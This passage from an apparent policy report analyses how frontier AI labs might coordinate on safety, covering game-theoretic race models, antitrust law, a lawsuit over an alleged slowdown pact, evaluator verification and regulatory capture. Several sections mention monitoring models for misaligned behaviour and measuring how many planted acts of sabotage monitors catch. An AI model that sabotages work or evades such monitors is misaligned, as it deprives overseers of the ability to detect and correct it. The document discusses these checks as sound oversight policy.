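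| White House accord | No, but it now has deadlines | Internal controls and audits, with one narrow goal on alignment |
| Paris call | No known means of enforcement | Testing, disclosure, common standards and shutting systems down |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, through agreements between each lab and its evaluators | Checking risk and alignment |

The only clearly binding agreements here are between individual labs and their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar arrangements, but neither has to continue if the other stops, so this is imitation more than coordination.

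None of these agreements would require labs to use a particular alignment method, which is reasonable while nobody knows which methods will work on much stronger models. Labs can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on how to train it. The danger is that they could all follow the same testing and reporting procedures without agreeing on how good the results have to be.

Monitoring is probably where the companies could most easily agree on a standard. Lehane calls it the most urgent place to start, and thinks developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work. A useful rule would need a number, such as the share of planted sabotage that a lab's monitors must catch before it can train a stronger model. OpenAI already says it will not let its models become harder to monitor beyond a certain limit. If it published that limit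 and other labs accepted it, they would share a rule about alignment, and each would have to decide what to do when a commercially valuable model failed to meet it.

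## What stands in the way of coordination?

A lab that holds back a valuable model to follow a shared rule is relying on its rivals to follow it too, and they may not want to. Even if they do, American competition law may forbid the agreement, trade secrets may make compliance hard to check, and smaller companies may suspect that the leading labs wrote the rule to keep them out.

### A race in which safety slows you down

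Competition is the oldest of these worries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

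A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the makers of Heron lead one rival by 0.3, both teams know it, and enmity is 1. If Heron's makers chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. It would do so because losing is worth nothing to it, while winning at that level gives it an almost 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Heron's makers can prevent this only by going down to 0.3, where the rival would have to drop every precaution just to draw level. They then win the race, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, they could choose a safety level of 0.6, because the rival would gain something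 from their success.

The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas. The maximum capability here is 1, so a team gains as much from dropping all its precautions as from the largest possible lead in capability.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
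| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Less enmity between labs helps a great deal, which is an argument for the friendships and joint projects that already connect them. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals' progress makes things worse, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that the race has a single winner, and that the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out. The real race may have no finish line, in which case being second for a few months would matter much less.

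### When trust is enough

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that labs may face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Labs can solve this and still compete, because they only have to maintain a decent level of safety. Whether they will depends on how much they trust one another and on how a lab would fare in each of four cases, since it and the others can each take care or cut corners.

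Here is an example with two labs. The numbers show how well Heron's makers do, and the other lab faces the same choice.

| | The other lab is careful | The other lab is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's makers are careful | 4 | 0 |
| Heron's makers are fast | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the other lab is careful, being careful is worth 4*p* on average. Being fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Being careful is better when:

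4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* > 2/3

If Heron's makers think the other lab is 60 per cent likely to be careful, they should go fast. If a conversation raises their estimate to 70 per cent, they should be careful too. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, credible talk can change what a lab does.

Now suppose that a fast lab facing a careful one gets 5 instead of 3. A lab that goes fast then gets 5 rather than 4 if the other lab is careful, and 2 rather than 0 if it isn't. Heron's makers should go fast whatever they believe the other lab will do, so talk alone won't change their choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both labs end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by being careful.

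Someone has to change the payoffs in that case. Suppose a law reduces any fast lab's payoff by 2. Going fast would then yield 3 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, so it would never be better than being careful.

Repetition can have a similar effect. If Heron's makers go fast once, they gain 1, but if the other lab responds by going fast from then on, they lose 2 in every later round. Being careful is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. That is a serious concern now that AI does a growing share of the labs' research, because a lab might expect a short lead to become permanent.

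Trust is also harder to achieve with more labs. Suppose being careful is worth 4 to a lab if all four of its rivals are careful, and 0 if any of them is fast. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, all four will be careful with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds threshold. So a company that trusts most of its American competitors might still refuse to slow down because of a Chinese one. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports limits on chip exports partly for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

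Amodei's main answer to competitive pressure is a "Race to the Top", in which staff and customers reward careful labs and other companies copy them. If those rewards gave a careful lab 1 instead of 0 when its rival went fast, the threshold in the first game would fall from two thirds to a half. Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers "woefully inadequate".

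Nobody knows the labs' real payoffs. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause put it at a disadvantage suggests that being careful alone hurts a lab, but it doesn't show how much a lab would gain by being the only one to move fast. Whether better communication could be enough for labs to coordinate depends on the size of that gain.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, without weighing their benefits. Lawyers call an agreement a "naked restraint" if it does nothing except reduce competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

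| Agreement | How a court would probably treat it | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Weigh it, and usually allow it | The labs also exchange prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common safety standards | Weigh it, looking at who gains | The standard shuts out competitors without a good safety reason |
| An agreed slowdown | Possibly condemn it outright | The labs decide together how good each product may be and when it may go on sale |

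A safety rationale doesn't automatically protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI down. One thought the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts from weighing other benefits, such as safety, against lost competition.

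The labs would therefore have a stronger case if they could show that a rule improves their products. An agreement not to sell any model before an outside test might be defensible, because customers want products that have been independently tested. An agreement that no lab may double its models' abilities within a year would be much harder to defend, even if it caused the same delay.

The law applies only to agreements, so a lab can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. It is less clear whether executives who answer one another in public are making an agreement. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,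 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and don't claim the safety worries are fake. They may struggle to prove an agreement, because Hassabis had said only that the details needed work, and saying that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing on a limit. But if executives respond to the lawsuit by saying less in public, outsiders will find it even harder to judge whether the labs are coordinating.

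### The dispute over a waiver

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. It suggests that the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

OpenAI disagreed. Altman said two days later that the company wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. He compared their work to cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

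Lehane and Amodei could both be right. Lehane was talking about safety work in general, which the law mostly allows, while Amodei also wanted labs to limit how fast they improve their models, which the law may not allow. The lawsuit has made their disagreement more awkward, because the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that they went ahead anyway.

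Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Officials may have been thinking of a broader request than Amodei's "narrow waiver". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

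The other agency, the Justice Department, was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, also thought existing law was sufficient, but he said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyber attacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a good model for sharing vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate on pace or release dates.

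According to Mondaq, the department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn. A lab can also ask the department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Most experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred such guidance to an exemption. But a letter wouldn't stop private citizens from suing, as the four subscribers have.

Congress could give the labs stronger protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. By mid-September the proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. It would help labs warn one another after an incident, but apparently would not help them agree to slow down.

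The simplest legal route to a slowdown is probably a law that requires one, because companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI self-improvement. Such a law would be politically difficult to pass because Trump opposes anything that would slow the industry down.

### What would a lab have to reveal?

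Even a lawful agreement needs a way to check that everyone is keeping it. In the first game above, a lab that plans to go fast still does better if its rival is careful, because it gets 3 instead of 2. That lab therefore has a reason to promise to be careful even if it doesn't intend to be, so its rivals have little reason to believe the promise.

To trust a lab's plan, rivals need to know whether the lab is following it and whether it would work. An independent evaluator can often check the first without telling rivals anything about training methods:

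| What the lab says | What the evaluator could examine | What rivals would learn |
|---|---|---|
| "We don't start a new frontier run until the last model's audit is finished" | Dates and computing records | Yes or no |
| "Our monitors catch 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage" | The monitors' response to sabotage that the evaluator plants | The score |
| "Our graders don't see the model's reasoning" | A random sample of what the graders receive | The error rate |
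| "A new model waits 14 days before it helps to build the next one" | Records of who used the model and when | Yes or no |
| "Our training method will keep much stronger models aligned" | The method, the data and tests on today's models | Very little, unless the lab explains the method |

The last claim is the most important one for alignment and the hardest to check. Even an evaluator who knows the whole method can't test it on models that don't exist yet. Rivals would have to study the method themselves, so labs have a good reason to publish alignment techniques even if they keep the rest of their training secret.

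How much the other checks help depends on how often the evaluator is wrong. Suppose Heron's makers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival is careful, so that out of 100 such rivals, 50 would be careful and 50 fast. An evaluator who approves every careful lab and catches 40 of the fast ones would approve 60 labs, 50 of them careful. Approval would therefore raise the probability that a rival is careful to 50/60, or 83 per cent, well above the two-thirds threshold. If the evaluator caught only 25 of the fast labs, the probability would be 50/75, exactly two thirds, and Heron's makers would gain nothing by being careful. This is why it matters that OpenAI has given its evaluators less access than Anthropic has given METR.

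Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators could also help with the problem Armstrong and colleagues identified, that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because they can publicly report a lab's precautions without revealing its progress. They could also reduce the labs' antitrust risk, because the companies wouldn't have to show one another their plans, though this wouldn't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

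Evaluators can't completely separate information about safety from information about capability. If labs agree to stop at a certain capability level and one of them stops, the others will learn that it has reached that level. METR's public estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models also gives competitors some idea of how hard they need to work. But keeping such information secret makes rivals trust one another less.

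Askell and colleagues suggest that labs open up gradually. For example, Heron's makers could let an evaluator check their computing records and go further only if a rival did the same. Each lab would then risk only a little at each stage and have less to gain by backing out.

### Do common rules protect the leaders?

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, made this charge against Amodei's proposal the day after it appeared, writing that the rules for such an important technology can't be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Lawmakers have raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that the stricter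 rules Amodei was then proposing would draw accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

Rules can protect large companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose every new model needs an outside evaluation that costs $10 million. A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on one evaluation, but a start-up with $100 million would spend 10 per cent. Ferguson objected that the leading companies wanted both barriers like this and permission to cooperate behind them.

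A slowdown might also preserve the current ranking of labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no lab would lose out by being careful, but a company in second place could take the phrase to mean that the leader would keep its lead. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, not to slowing down or regulation.

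Anthropic answers that it has supported regulation for years despite such accusations, and that it accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It can also point out that a rule for only the most capable models, like the one planned for the Standards Authority, would restrict the leaders first. Under such a pace limit, a smaller company could keep improving its models until it caught up.

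This is a good answer for rules that apply only at the frontier, but it doesn't address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. The founders could set the threshold just low enough to include a rising competitor, or choose tests that suit their own models. Smaller developers and independent experts would need a real say in the standards, and the authority would have to publish its reasons.

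The Standards Authority might also need government oversight. Askell and colleagues compare two American industries that tried to regulate themselves. Experts generally consider the nuclear industry's scheme, which inspects power plants, more successful than the chemical industry's. One possible reason is that a federal regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. Without government oversight, the Standards Authority would be more like the chemical industry's scheme.
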